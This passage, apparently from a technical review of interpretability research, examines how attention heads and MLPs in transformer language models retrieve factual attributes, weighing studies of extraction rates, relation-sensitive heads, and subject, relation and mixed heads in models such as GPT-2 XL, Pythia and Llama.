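The first layer made a large difference everywhere. GPT-2 XL's extraction rate was 0.05 with embeddings at the non-subject positions and 0.59 with the first layer's output there. Embeddings may be too different from the vectors that later layers normally receive for the heads to use, whatever information the embeddings encode. The results for layers 5, 10 and 20 are therefore better evidence about enrichment than those for layer 0.

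Even those results don't show which half of the head needs the enrichment. A vector from layer 5 may contain too little about the Colosseum for the OV circuit to write "Italy". Alternatively, the QK circuit may not detect that the vector represents a landmark, so the head attends to something else. Holding the attention weights at their original values would test the OV circuit alone.

### What the rate can miss

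A layer has an extraction event only if it ranks the answer first on its own, but the model's prediction depends on the sum of all layers' contributions. Suppose two layers make the following contributions on a prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, and nothing else in the model affects these three tokens.

| | basketball | NBA | tennis |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Second layer | 1.0 | 0 | 1.1 |
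| Sum | 2.0 | 1.2 | 1.1 |

The first layer's top token is "NBA" and the second layer's is "tennis", so there is no extraction event. The model still predicts "basketball" by a wide margin, and all the support for "basketball" came from attention. Chughtai and colleagues argue that factual recall is generally additive in this way, so such cases may account for some of the 31.8 per cent of GPT-2 XL queries without an attention event.

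Now suppose the same two outputs came from two heads in a single layer. The layer's output would be their sum, which ranks "basketball" first, so the query would have an extraction event. Only the heads' positions in the model differ between the two cases. We also can't use an event to identify a head that extracts the answer, because neither head here ranks "basketball" first.

The count can also err in the other direction, because it ignores the size of an update. A layer has an event if it raises the logit of "Italy" by 0.01 and the logit of every other token by less. Another layer could raise the logit of "Italy" by 5 and have no event, if it raised that of "Rome" by 5.1. So the extraction rate doesn't measure the share of the answer's logit that attention supplies.

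The extraction rate, like the search of the weights, has no baseline for answers that attention would favour regardless of the subject. On prompts about people's native languages, a layer that always ranked "French" first would produce an extraction event for every native French speaker. Pairing each layer's output with the answer to a different query about the same relation would provide a baseline.

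The test compares attention's output with the model's own prediction, so an extraction event on a wrong answer would mean that attention had produced the wrong answer. Because Geva and colleagues used only correct answers, their extraction rate can't show whether recall fails because attention never retrieves the fact or because the model loses it afterwards.

Both kinds of failure occur. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) gave Llama-3.2-3B factual prompts in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it failed on 78.7 per cent of them. In about a fifth of the failures, the correct answer in English was the top token of the projected residual stream at layer 21, but the model didn't then give it in the prompt's language. In the rest, the English answer was not the top token at that layer.

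### Extraction rates in other models

Several newer papers report measures with similar names, but few count the same thing. The closest match is in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?* (Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024), which uses the original definition layer by layer, again on correct answers only. The paper studies prompts in English and up to ten other languages. Two of its models, XGLM (7.5 billion parameters) and EuroLLM (9 billion), predict text from left to right like GPT-2. The third, mT5-xl, has an encoder that reads the prompt and a decoder that writes the answer, connected by cross-attention.

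In English, attention dominated extraction in XGLM and EuroLLM, as it did in GPT-2 XL. In most of the other languages, the MLPs played a prominent part. Fierro and colleagues checked whether these MLPs were only forwarding answers from attention, and found that many MLP events had no attention event before them. In mT5, cross-attention led, with peaks in layers 19 and 22. Fierro and colleagues published the rates as curves over the layers, so they give no single figure to compare with 68.2 per cent. The number of correctly completed facts ranges from 2,332 for EuroLLM in English to 6 for XGLM in Japanese, and they left out the languages with too few.

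The requirement that the top token match the prediction could produce some of the difference in extraction rates between languages, as Fierro and colleagues suggest. Suppose that attention writes "Buddhism" on a Japanese prompt and a later MLP converts it into the Japanese word. Only the MLP's update would count as an extraction event, though attention retrieved the fact. Lu and colleagues found a similar pattern in Llama-3.2-3B, where the English answer tends to appear first and MLPs in layers 22 to 27 do most of the conversion. In XGLM and EuroLLM, however, Fierro and colleagues found that the language of the prompt reaches the final position just before extraction, which leaves less need for a separate translation step. Counting events for the English answer as well would help show how much of the difference comes from the matching requirement.

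Patching experiments provide some of the best evidence that extraction events mark a real change in the model. Researchers inserted the vector at the final position of one prompt, such as "The capital of France is", into the same layer and position of another, such as "The language spoken in Germany is". If the model then answered "Berlin", the inserted vector contained the relation but not yet the answer. If it answered "Paris", the vector already contained the answer. In English, the switch from "Berlin" to "Paris" came at the layers where the extraction rate peaked. This suggests that vocabulary projection detects an answer without a long delay, although an answer could in principle be present well before it became readable.

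Lu and colleagues use the name "extraction rate" for two measures. In an appendix, they count only the earliest layer at which an update's top token matches, to avoid counting repeats. Attention in layer 15 of Llama-3.2-3B stands out for English prompts and is less prominent for the other languages. The heights of these curves are not comparable with the original per-layer rates, which include every matching layer, but their sum over all layers should give the share of queries with at least one event. What counts as a match in the other languages is less clear, because the definition refers to the model's final prediction while the discussion refers to the correct English answer. The "answer extraction rate" in the main text is based on the whole residual stream at the final position, which includes the output of every earlier attention and MLP layer, so it can't show whether attention or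 the MLPs supplied the answer. This rate rises from layer 15 and peaks at layer 21.

The nearest measure for Qwen is the "objects rate" in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, a looser version of the attributes rate. It counts how many of 50 top tokens are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 between sentence embeddings. The experiment removes attention or MLP updates at the subject's last token over five consecutive layers, using 100 correctly completed prompts per model. The measure therefore concerns how the model builds the subject's representation rather than what attention writes at the final position, and the same is true of the paper's causal results for Qwen.

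## How the relation changes attention to the subject

Geva and colleagues describe the last step of recall as the final position "querying" the enriched subject. On the Colosseum prompt, the words "is in the country of" would make certain heads attend to "Colosseum", and those heads would write "Italy". This description combines four premises:

1. Information about the relation reaches the final position before the attribute does.
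2. That information enters the queries of the heads that extract attributes.
3. It changes how much those heads attend to the subject.
4. The change in attention decides which attribute the model predicts.

No premise implies the next. For example, information about the relation could reach the final position and help an MLP promote countries in general without changing how strongly any head attends to "Colosseum".

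### Which information arrives first

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J to test the order in which information from the subject and from the other earlier positions reaches the final position. They blocked the final position's attention to one or the other within a window of layers, moved that window through the model, and measured how far the probability of the original answer fell.

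Blocking the subject lowered the probability by up to 60 per cent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the non-subject positions lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, and this effect came in earlier layers. Fierro and colleagues' patching experiments are consistent with this order.

The order is more reliable than the sizes, because part of the 60 per cent comes from disrupting the attention sink. The timing is also approximate, since each window covered close to a fifth of the model's layers.

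Tokens after the subject can pick up facts about it, so non-subject positions can carry more than the relation. In Pythia-6.9B, Chughtai and colleagues found that head L26H6 wrote "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. When they blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head wrote much the same sports for every player. Blocking the non-subject positions in a model like this therefore removes facts about the subject as well as the relation.

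The knockout results support the first premise fairly well, but they aren't evidence for or against the other three. If the relation only promoted countries in general, blocking it would still make "Italy" less likely.

### What a change in attention can do

Suppose a prompt has three positions, a first token, a subject and a relation, and a head at the end of the prompt gives them the scores (2, 4, 1). The subject's attention weight is

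$$\frac{e^{4}}{e^{2}+e^{4}+e^{1}} = \frac{54.6}{64.7} \approx 0.84$$

With a different relation, the scores are (2, 1, 1), and the subject's weight falls to 0.21. The head now writes a quarter as much from the subject, but if that output favoured "Italy" over "Rome" before, it still does.

With two heads, the relation can change which of two answers gets the higher logit by changing how much each head attends to the subject. Suppose that, for each unit of attention to "Colosseum", head A adds 3 to the logit of "Italy" and 1 to that of "Rome", while head B adds 1 to "Italy" and 3 to "Rome".

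| Relation | Weight of head A | Weight of head B | "Italy" | "Rome" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is in the country of | 0.84 | 0.21 | 2.73 | 1.47 |
| is in the city of | 0.21 | 0.84 | 1.47 | 2.73 |

Neither head has changed its mapping. The relation has selected between the heads, and the answer follows from that selection.

This design needs heads with suitably different OV maps. The MLP-free construction in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* uses one head for each relation. A model with about a thousand heads has too few heads to do that for every relation people might ask about, but it could cover many more relations by combining heads.

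The same theorem also allows a design in which attention need not select anything. Each subject's embedding holds a separate block for every attribute, and a small MLP picks out the block that matches the relation. The researchers found a similar mechanism in toy models trained on random facts. They froze the trained MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings that encoded new facts, and the MLP still selected the right answers. A transformer can therefore recall facts without relation-dependent attention, so experiments are needed to tell whether real models use such attention.

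#### Separating the query from competition

The subject's attention weight can change even when its score doesn't. With scores of (2, 4, 5.3), the subject's score is still 4, but its weight is again 0.21 because the relation token gets most of the attention.

Chughtai and colleagues argue that when the relation follows the subject, it can influence a head's attention to the subject only through the query. This is true of the attention score, because the subject's key is already fixed. But the attention weight also depends on the keys of the relation tokens, which change with the relation.

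One way to separate the two effects is to compare the subject $S$ with the first token:

$$\frac{\alpha_{N,S}}{\alpha_{N,1}} = e^{\,s_{N,S}-s_{N,1}}$$

Competition from the relation tokens cancels out of this ratio. It is 7.4 for the scores (2, 4, 1) and also for (2, 4, 5.3), but 0.37 for (2, 1, 1). If the first token and the subject both come before the relation, their keys stay the same when the relation changes, so only the query can alter the ratio. For two relations that produce the final-position vectors $x_N$ and $x'_N$ at the head's input, the change in its logarithm is

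$$\frac{(x_N - x'_N)\,W_{QK}\,(x_S - x_1)^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

If this is zero, the relation doesn't steer the head towards the subject, even if the weight on the subject changes. In a rotary model, the two relations must also have the same number of tokens, or the distance to the subject changes too. The studies below report attention weights rather than this ratio, so their results can partly reflect competition from other tokens.

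### Relation-sensitive heads in Pythia-2.8B

Chughtai and colleagues compared the attention patterns of several heads that extract facts from the subject. The prompts were about Michael Jordan and varied the relation, such as his sport, country or language. The heads attended substantially to his name whatever the relation.

L22H17, the basketball head, gave his name a very high attention weight for every relation. L17H2, which writes places, attended to it more when the prompt asked for a country or city. Attention from some of the other heads also varied between prompts, but Chughtai and colleagues could not interpret most of this variation.

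They found only a handful of heads whose attention followed the relation in an interpretable way, all of them concerning countries, and concluded that this mechanism was relatively unimportant in their examples. Most subject-reading heads instead "misfire", writing attributes the prompt didn't ask for. On "Michael Jordan is from the country of", for instance, some head still writes "basketball", and other contributions have to outweigh it.

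This kind of selection can be coarse. L17H2 attends more to the subject when the question is about a country or a city, so its attention helps separate questions about places from questions about sport, but it doesn't distinguish countries from cities.

The evidence against the third premise is limited, though. The comparison used one famous subject and a selection of heads that read almost entirely from the subject, leaving out those that read from both subject and relation. The relations also differed in length, which changes the distance to the subject, and that distance can itself affect attention in a rotary model such as Pythia. Chughtai and colleagues looked for patterns they could interpret, so their "handful" may not include every head whose attention changed.

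### A test in four newer models

*Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* reports different findings. It mainly studies facts that change with the year, which it calls an anchor. For example, the correct completion of "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" is Real Madrid, but for 2020 it is Juventus. One of the experiments also changes the relation, which makes it a much larger test of whether the relation redirects attention.

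The researchers used four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. They took their facts from TempLAMA, a dataset of questions about the years 2010 to 2020, and put five completed examples before each query. They kept only facts for which the model was right for at least two years with different correct answers.

For each prompt, they swapped the relation for another with the same number of tokens, such as "was attending" for "played for". As a comparison, they changed only the year. Within each layer, they converted the heads' attention weights on the subject's last token into shares $\pi_h$ that add up to one, and measured the distance between the shares before and after a swap:

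$$D = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_h |\pi_h - \pi'_h|$$

The distance $D$ is 0 if every head keeps its share, and 1 if entirely different heads read the subject. In the two-head example, head A's share falls from 0.8 to 0.2 and head B's rises from 0.2 to 0.8, so $D$ is 0.6. Changing the relation produced a larger distance than changing the year at every layer of all four models.

#### Removing the relation-sensitive heads

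Attention can change without affecting the answer, so the researchers also ran an ablation. They scored each head by how much more its attention to the subject changed with the relation than with the year:

$$\text{sensitivity}_h = \text{average of}\;\big(|\alpha_h - \alpha_h^{\text{relation}}| - |\alpha_h - \alpha_h^{\text{year}}|\big)$$

They selected the top 10 per cent of heads using four-fifths of the facts, without looking at the answers' logits, and tested them on the remaining fifth. In the test, they removed what these heads carried from the subject's last token to the final position and left the rest of each head's output in place. The table shows how often this changed the model's top token, which had originally been correct.

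| Model | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 63% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 52% |
| Ministral-8B | about 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | about 67% |

Removing the same number of the heads most sensitive to the year changed only 2 to 5 per cent of answers. The fairer control, which removed random heads from the same layers, matched as closely as possible for the size of what they carry from the subject, changed 8 to 12 per cent. Up to half the heads in a layer could be among those selected, so the closest match may sometimes have been much smaller, but this seems unlikely to explain such a wide gap.

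The result appears to contradict the finding in Pythia that relation-sensitive heads were few and relatively unimportant, partly because the two studies counted different things. The heads in Pythia whose attention varied without an interpretable pattern could all rank as relation-sensitive here. The 10 per cent is also a quota that any ranking of heads would fill. It would amount to about 100 of Llama's 1,024 heads if the ranking covered every layer, but a few of them could be responsible for most of the damage. The models, prompts and facts also differ.

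#### What the ablation leaves open

The ablation removes everything the selected heads carry from the subject's last token, not just the part that depends on the relation. Suppose a head gives the subject a weight of 0.6 for one relation and 0.5 for another. If this head counts as relation-sensitive, the ablation removes the full 0.6. So the result shows that the model's answer depends on what these heads read from the subject, but not that the difference between 0.6 and 0.5 determines the answer.

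A direct test of the fourth premise would change only the heads' attention weights. For example, the selected heads could process "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" with the attention weights they had on "Cristiano Ronaldo was attending". If the model then favoured a school over a football club, this would show that the change in attention selects the attribute. The study did not include this experiment. It provides good evidence that attention shifts with the relation and that these heads matter, but the claim that the shift selects the attribute remains an inference.

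### When the relation comes before the subject

In a prompt such as "The capital of France is", the vector at "France" can already depend on the relation. A head's OV map is fixed, but its input can therefore change with the relation. With the same attention weight on "France", the same head could write "Paris" for this prompt and "French" for a prompt about the language of France. The relation would then select the attribute at the subject's position, before any head at the end of the prompt reads it.

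The temporal study found this kind of effect when the prompt specified a year, which always came before the subject. The researchers took the vector at the subject's last token from a prompt about one year and inserted it into an otherwise identical prompt about another year. This raised the logit of the first year's answer, lowered the logit of the second year's answer, and hardly changed the logits of answers for other years. The effect was largest in the middle layers.

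To test whether the inserted vector contained only a general signal for the year, the researchers estimated such a signal from other subjects and added that instead. It restored at most 10 per cent of the logit difference between the two answers, while the real vector restored 24 to 38 per cent, depending on the model. Most of the change was therefore specific to the subject, as it would be if the vector for Ronaldo in 2010 already favoured Real Madrid.

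The final position also read the year directly. When the researchers allowed only the subject or only the final position to attend to the year, each route favoured the correct answer, and on most queries both did. The sum of the two gains was within 5 per cent of the gain from both routes together in three models, and 7 per cent below it in the DeepSeek model. The route through the subject supplied 64 to 75 per cent of that sum for questions about the position someone held, but only 20 to 46 per cent for questions about a sports team.

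Attention did little of the selection on the direct route. The researchers took the difference between what the final position reads from the two years and added it to the run with the wrong year. This restored up to half of the logit difference between the two answers, but at most 1 per cent when they held the MLP outputs at the final position fixed. The heads therefore carried information about the year, and the MLPs converted it into a logit difference between the answers, much like the MLP selector in the toy models.

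A year isn't a relation, and the researchers always placed the relation after the subject. They did not test other orders because moving the year after the subject in English either changes the construction or produces unusual sentences. Geva and colleagues varied the order of subject and relation, and reported that the non-subject positions still had their main effect earlier than the subject. So the final position seems to read the relation first, but the subject's vector may also depend on the relation.

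Word order therefore limits what an attention measurement can show. On a prompt such as "The capital of France is", changing the relation can alter the query, the subject's key and the subject's value at once. To attribute the new answer to attention alone, researchers would have to hold the subject's vector fixed.

### Attention as a sign that the model knows the subject

L22H17 attends more to basketball players than to other athletes, so its attention depends strongly on the subject's key. Two studies suggest a similar pattern on a larger scale, with models attending more to subjects they know about.

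In *Attention Satisfies* (2023), Yuksekgonul, Chandrasekaran and colleagues studied factual errors in the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama-2. In one test, they asked the models for the birth years of basketball players and measured the size of what the attention heads carried from the player's name to the final position. They added this up over the layers and grouped the questions by the total. The models were more accurate in the groups with larger totals.

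This measure mixes attention with content, since a head can carry little from a name either because its attention weight is small or because its OV map produces a short vector. A second test used a linear regression to predict each player's popularity, measured by the player's number of Wikidata site links, from the attention weights alone. On held-out players, the rank correlation was at least 0.65 in all three models.

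The relation was the same throughout the birth-year test, so the differences in attention reflect the players and not the question. Fame could explain much of the pattern, because the training data contains more about famous players, and the model may both represent them better and attend to them more. The correlation can be useful even if attention doesn't cause the accuracy. Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a probe that predicts errors from attention about as well as the model's confidence does. It could also predict errors halfway through the layers, before the model produced an answer.

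#### Changing attention through the subject's vector

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) provide causal evidence. They applied sparse autoencoders to Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, using questions about basketball players, films, cities and songs. Sparse autoencoders are networks trained to rewrite an internal vector as a sum of a few directions, each of which often has a recognisable meaning. The researchers counted an entity as known if the model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong.

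Some directions were active almost only on known entities and others almost only on unknown ones, across all four types. In the smaller model, one direction was active on "Michael Jordan" and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan". The directions that best separated known from unknown entities were in the middle layers, before the heads that extract attributes.

Two of those heads in the 2-billion-parameter model, L18H5 and L20H3, attended more to known entities. To test whether the directions caused this, Ferrando and colleagues added them to the vector at the entity's last token. The "unknown" direction reduced attention to the entity, even for known entities, and the "known" direction increased it. They compared these effects with those of a random vector of the same length. In the 9-billion-parameter model, the "unknown" directions had a subtler effect.

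The intervention changed the subject's vector but not the question, so it shows that information in the key can raise or lower a head's attention. In the same paper's refusal experiments, the added vector was about twice as long as the residual stream. If the attention experiments used a similar strength, the model's own recognition signal could have a considerably smaller effect.

These findings complicate the idea that the query from the final position determines attention to the subject. A head may attend to "Colosseum" partly because the token's vector signals a familiar subject, whatever relation the prompt contains. In a study that varies both the subject and the relation, this could look like an effect of the relation. Comparing relations for the same subject, as in the experiments on Michael Jordan and in the temporal study, avoids the problem.

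### Tracing an attention score to its causes

The studies above measure how attention changes, but not which information in the query and key changes it. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, developed a method for this at Anthropic. They use sparse autoencoders to write the vectors at both positions as sums of features, which are directions with a strength:

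$$x_N \approx \sum_a f_a u_a, \qquad x_S \approx \sum_b g_b v_b$$

Here $u_a$ and $v_b$ are the directions, and $f_a$ and $g_b$ are their strengths. Because the score is linear in each vector, it splits into one term for every pair of features:

$$s_{N,S} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_{a,b} f_a\,g_b\;u_a\,W_{QK}\,v_b^{\top} \;+\; \text{bias and error terms}$$

If the relation makes a head attend more to the subject, some of the large terms should pair a relation feature in the query with a subject feature in the key. If the head would attend to the subject whatever the relation, the large terms should instead involve the query's bias or features unrelated to the question.

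Kamath and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku that closely resembles a factual relation. The model completes "Le contraire de 'petit' est" (the opposite of "small" is) with "grand" (big). They found that a limited group of heads connected features for "small" with features for "large", and that features for "opposite" in the query contributed to these heads' attention scores. When they weakened the "opposite" features, "grand" became less likely, and the model began to predict "petit" and similar words, such as "faible" (weak).

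We would expect this result if the query selected among heads. Heads whose OV maps turn "small" into "large" would contribute less, and heads that carry "small" unchanged would then dominate. The experiment is probably the closest existing test of the second and fourth premises together. But it uses only one prompt, which is about the meaning of a word and puts the relation before the subject. Kamath and colleagues also don't say whether they changed features only inside the QK circuits, as they did in another example. If the weakened features also reached the MLPs, attention may not account for the whole effect.

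In their multiple-choice example, some heads attended to correct answers by default, because of the bias in the query, and attended to them more when the context called for a multiple-choice answer. L17H2 may work similarly, attending somewhat to the subject on every prompt and more when the question is about a place.

The method explains scores, not attention weights, so it doesn't directly show why a head attended to one position instead of another. Kamath and colleagues can inspect the terms for every position, but they have no automatic way to find the ones that matter for the competition between positions. For factual recall, a natural first step would be to compare the terms for the subject with those for the first token.

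Other researchers are also looking for the few directions that determine a head's attention. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features that the model writes into tokens and attention heads then read. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the space that queries and keys share into small, interpretable parts, and finds parts that correspond to categories of meaning in large language models. If a category such as "country" has its own part of this space, researchers could remove that part from the query alone and check whether a head like L17H2 still attends more when the prompt asks for a country.

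## Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads

The relation can also influence the answer without changing how much any head attends to the subject. At the end of the Colosseum prompt, a head can attend to the word "country" and write the names of many countries, including Italy. Chughtai and colleagues found both heads of this kind and heads that read from the subject. They argue that the model reaches the answer mostly by adding the two kinds of contribution.

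### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

Splitting a head's direct logit attribution by position gives one term for each position it attends to:

$$\mathrm{DLA}_t(h) = \sum_{j \le N} A_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{\alpha_{N,j}\;\hat{x}_j\,W_V W_O\,w_t}{\sigma}$$

Here $t$ is the correct answer and $\hat{x}_j$ is the normalised residual stream at position $j$. Adding up the terms for the subject tokens gives $A_S$, and adding up those for the relation tokens gives $A_R$. Chughtai and colleagues average each sum over all prompts with the same relation, then classify the head by the ratio of the two averages:

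$$\rho = \frac{\bar{A}_S}{\bar{A}_R}$$

A subject head has a ratio $\bar{A}_S / \bar{A}_R$ above 10. A relation head has a ratio between 0 and 1/10. Every other head is a mixed head. The classification applies to one relation at a time, so a head can be a subject head for countries and a different kind for sports.

The paper's formula normalises each position's term separately. Taken literally, this would cancel the attention weight, because normalisation removes the length of a vector. But the published values for the subject and relation tokens add up almost exactly to the head's total, so they must have been calculated with a shared scale, as in the formula above.

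#### The prompts

Chughtai and colleagues wrote their dataset by hand. It has 106 prompts on ten relations, including a landmark's country, a product's maker and a food's main nutrient. Each relation has 6 to 15 subjects. They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8B and kept a prompt if the correct answer had one of the model's ten highest logits, usually the highest.

The dataset leaves out facts that the model could answer by copying from the subject's name, such as which city the Sydney Opera House is in. It also leaves out answers with common synonyms, because the model would split its probability between words such as "football" and "soccer". Most of the remaining facts have a small set of possible answers, such as sports, countries or cities. A relation head can promote all the likely sports at once, but it would be much harder for a head to promote all the possible authors of a book. The data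 may therefore make relation heads look more useful than they are for facts in general.

#### How firm the boundaries are

Chughtai and colleagues call the boundaries "somewhat arbitrary", as their example of L26H8 illustrates. They class it as a mixed head for countries. On the Colosseum prompt, it adds 0.963 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject and 0.109 from the relation, a ratio of about 9. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, it adds 1.815 and 0.086 to the logit of "France", a ratio of about 21. If they classified heads separately for each prompt, L26H8 would be a mixed head on the first and a subject head on the second.

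The mixed class also includes heads for which the ratio makes little sense. If a head adds 1.0 to the answer when attending to the subject and subtracts 0.02 when attending to the relation, its ratio is −50. This falls in neither range, so the head counts as mixed even though all its support for the answer comes from the subject.

### The three kinds on a question about sport

In Pythia-2.8B, the ten heads with the largest attribution on "plays the sport of" prompts are two subject heads, one relation head and seven mixed heads. On "is in the country of" prompts, they are four subject heads, two relation heads and four mixed heads. Chughtai and colleagues also found all three kinds for these two relations in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B.

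**Subject heads.** L16H20 and L21H9 are subject heads for this relation, and both write "basketball" for Michael Jordan. On the same prompt, L17H2, a subject head for countries, writes "USA" and "Chicago" in proportion to how much it attends to him.

The model's final logits contain traces of such irrelevant attributes. For the prompt "Tom Brady plays the sport of", "football" ranks first, but "quarterback" ranks fifth and "Gisele Bündchen", the fashion model he married, ranks 35th among more than 50,000 tokens. "Quarterback" could rank high just because its unembedding column is close to that of "football". Bündchen's rank is harder to explain this way, so it is better evidence that heads write facts irrelevant to the prompt.

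**Relation heads.** On the prompt about Jordan, the top tokens of the most important relation head are "games", "roles", "role" and "genres". "Soccer" comes sixth, "ballet" 17th and "violin" 28th, while "basketball" is only 31st. The second relation head promotes "football", "chess", "opera" and "JavaScript". Both heads seem to respond to the word "plays" as much as to "sport".

To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the top five relation heads with their outputs on a prompt about a different subject. On questions about sport, the model did no worse on average. On questions about countries, the probability of the right answer didn't fall either, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly. These heads therefore carry little or no information about the subject in this model.

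**Mixed heads.** L22H15 reads from both places. The table gives its contributions to the correct sport for three athletes, and to "games" for comparison.

| Athlete | Correct sport, from the name | Correct sport, from the relation | "Games", from the relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan (basketball) | 0.40 | 1.03 | 1.08 |
| Mike Trout (baseball) | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Tom Brady (football) | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

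For these three athletes, the name contributes 0.60 on average and the relation contributes 0.73, which gives a ratio of 0.83, so the head is clearly mixed by the definition.

Other mixed heads are less accurate. L17H30 mostly writes "players", "player" and "play", and "basketball" ranks 35th for Jordan. L18H25 writes "skating" for Jordan and "Golf" for Trout, a baseball player. Both count as mixed heads because the ratio depends only on the correct token, even when the head promotes other tokens more strongly.

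### Additive recall

Chughtai and colleagues call recall additive if it meets three conditions:

1. Several components each contribute directly and independently to the correct answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit.
2. The components differ in kind, so they favour noticeably different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions reinforce each other on the correct answer, even if that answer is not the top token of any component by itself.

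They illustrate this with a network that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6, or it could add 1 if the number is even, add 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtract 1.5. With the second method, only multiples of 6 get a positive score. For example, 12 gets 0.5, 10 gets −0.5 and 7 gets −1.5. This method is additive, and neither of its tests is enough alone.

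For factual recall, the two tests are whether an answer is true of Michael Jordan and whether it is a sport. Suppose that subject heads add 3 to the logits of "basketball", "NBA" and "USA", and that relation heads add 3 to those of "basketball", "tennis" and "golf". "Basketball" gets 6 and each of the others gets 3. After the softmax, this difference of 3 makes "basketball" $e^3$, or about 20, times as likely as any of the other answers. Promoting some wrong answers therefore does little harm, and Chughtai and colleagues speculate that this is one reason why training might favour this design.

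MLPs at the final position also contribute to the second test. On the Eiffel Tower prompt, the top tokens of the combined MLP output include "Niger", "Georgia" and the beginning of "Burkina Faso", and the output doesn't particularly favor France. Chughtai and colleagues found that each kind of head and the MLPs supplied a substantial part of the correct answer's logit.

#### What the three conditions rule out

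The first condition is easy to meet. The final logits are a sum over all components (apart from normalisation), so most correct answers will have several components that raise their logits. The second has no numerical threshold. The third is the most informative, because a researcher can check whether the answer has the highest logit in the sum but not in the individual components' contributions.

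Heads can fail the requirement of independence even when their contributions add up in the logits, as those of L16H20 and L21H9 do. L21H9 gets much of its information about sport from L16H20, so removing L16H20 would also weaken L21H9.

Addition also has a limit that the ten relations don't test. Suppose someone was born in Poland and died in France. The answers to "was born in the country of" and "died in the country of" are both countries, so heads and MLPs that promote countries in general would treat the two questions alike. If the subject heads also write "Poland" and "France" with the same strength for both questions, the sum can't favor the right country for each. The model would need another mechanism, such as attention that changes with the relation, which *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* reports in newer models. The hand-written data contains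 no pair of relations whose answers are two different countries, or two different cities, for the same subject.

### Subject information on the relation tokens

The values for L22H15 raise a problem for the split by source token. This head's output from the relation tokens alone ranks basketball above other sports for Jordan and baseball above the others for Trout. The words "plays the sport of" are the same in both prompts, so information about the athlete must already have reached those tokens.

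An earlier attention head can move it there. Suppose that head $g$ attends from the relation token $R$ to the subject $S$ with weight $\beta$. The residual stream at $R$ then contains a general part $r$ and a part that came from the subject. Leaving normalisation at the heads' inputs aside, a later head $h$ that reads from $R$ contributes

$$A_R = \frac{\alpha_{N,R}}{\sigma}\,\Big(r + \beta\,x_S\,W_{OV}^{g}\Big)\,W_{OV}^{h}\,w_t$$

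The second term depends on the athlete, but the attribution assigns all of $A_R$ to the relation. The split is based on the position a head reads from, which may not be where the information first entered the model.

The clearest case is L26H6 in Pythia-6.9B, which writes the right sport for Jordan and Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. It counts as a relation head by the ratio. Chughtai and colleagues suspected that an earlier head had copied facts about the player onto the token "sport", so that L26H6 would read the usual list of sports with the right one already boosted.

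With all attention from the relation tokens to the subject blocked, L26H6 no longer favoured the right sport. Its preference therefore depends on information that other heads bring from the subject to those tokens.

The knockout doesn't quite settle which route the information takes. Chughtai and colleagues define the relation tokens to include the final token, "of", where the model makes its prediction. Subject heads in earlier layers write the player's sport into the residual stream at "of", and a later head can read it there by attending to its own position. The researchers don't say whether they also blocked attention from "of". If they did, the result is consistent with both this shorter route and a route through "sport".

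#### A weaker result for mixed heads

They ran a similar test on six mixed heads in Pythia-2.8B, with three prompts for each. This time they blocked attention to the subject from every relation token except the last and recorded how the correct answer's rank changed in what each head read from the relation tokens.

The answer fell in 11 of the 18 cases, rose in 3 and stayed in place in 4. The median change was 2 places for the worse. The average was 167 places for the worse, but almost all of that comes from L26H8 on the Taj Mahal prompt, where the rank of "India" went from 22,594 to 25,454. A head that ranks "India" so low wasn't supplying the answer in the first place. Without this case, the average is 9 places.

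The small effect is not strong evidence that little information moved, because the last token could still attend to the subject. After the knockout, L22H15 ranked "basketball" first in what it read from the relation tokens on the Jordan prompt. The head may have read the sport at "of", where earlier heads had written it.

Chughtai and colleagues saw this effect in relation heads only in the larger Pythia model, a result they describe as preliminary. They suggest that larger models may use more sophisticated circuits. A natural next step is to repeat the swap of relation-head outputs between subjects in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. If its relation heads carry the player's sport, swapping their outputs should damage the answer, which it did not do in the smaller model.

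The split by source token is harder to interpret in longer prompts, since models can store information on many tokens between the subject and the end. When the relation comes first, as in "The capital of France is", the split would mistakenly attribute any information about the relation in the vector at "France" to the subject.

### Whether the head is the right unit

The three labels depend on the assumption that a head does one describable job for a given relation, which looks less secure on a wider range of prompts.

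#### What the same heads write on other prompts

Chughtai and colleagues ran 10,000 random prompts from CounterFact through Pythia-2.8B. For nine important heads, three of each kind, they listed the 50 tokens with the highest attribution on any prompt. They named each head's categories by hand after reading its top 500 tokens. The table shows six of the nine heads.

| Head | Kind | Some of its top tokens | Their description |
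|---|---|---|---|
| L21H9 | Subject | stock, beer, tennis, coffee, gun, wrestling | Hedonism, wealth, sport, violence |
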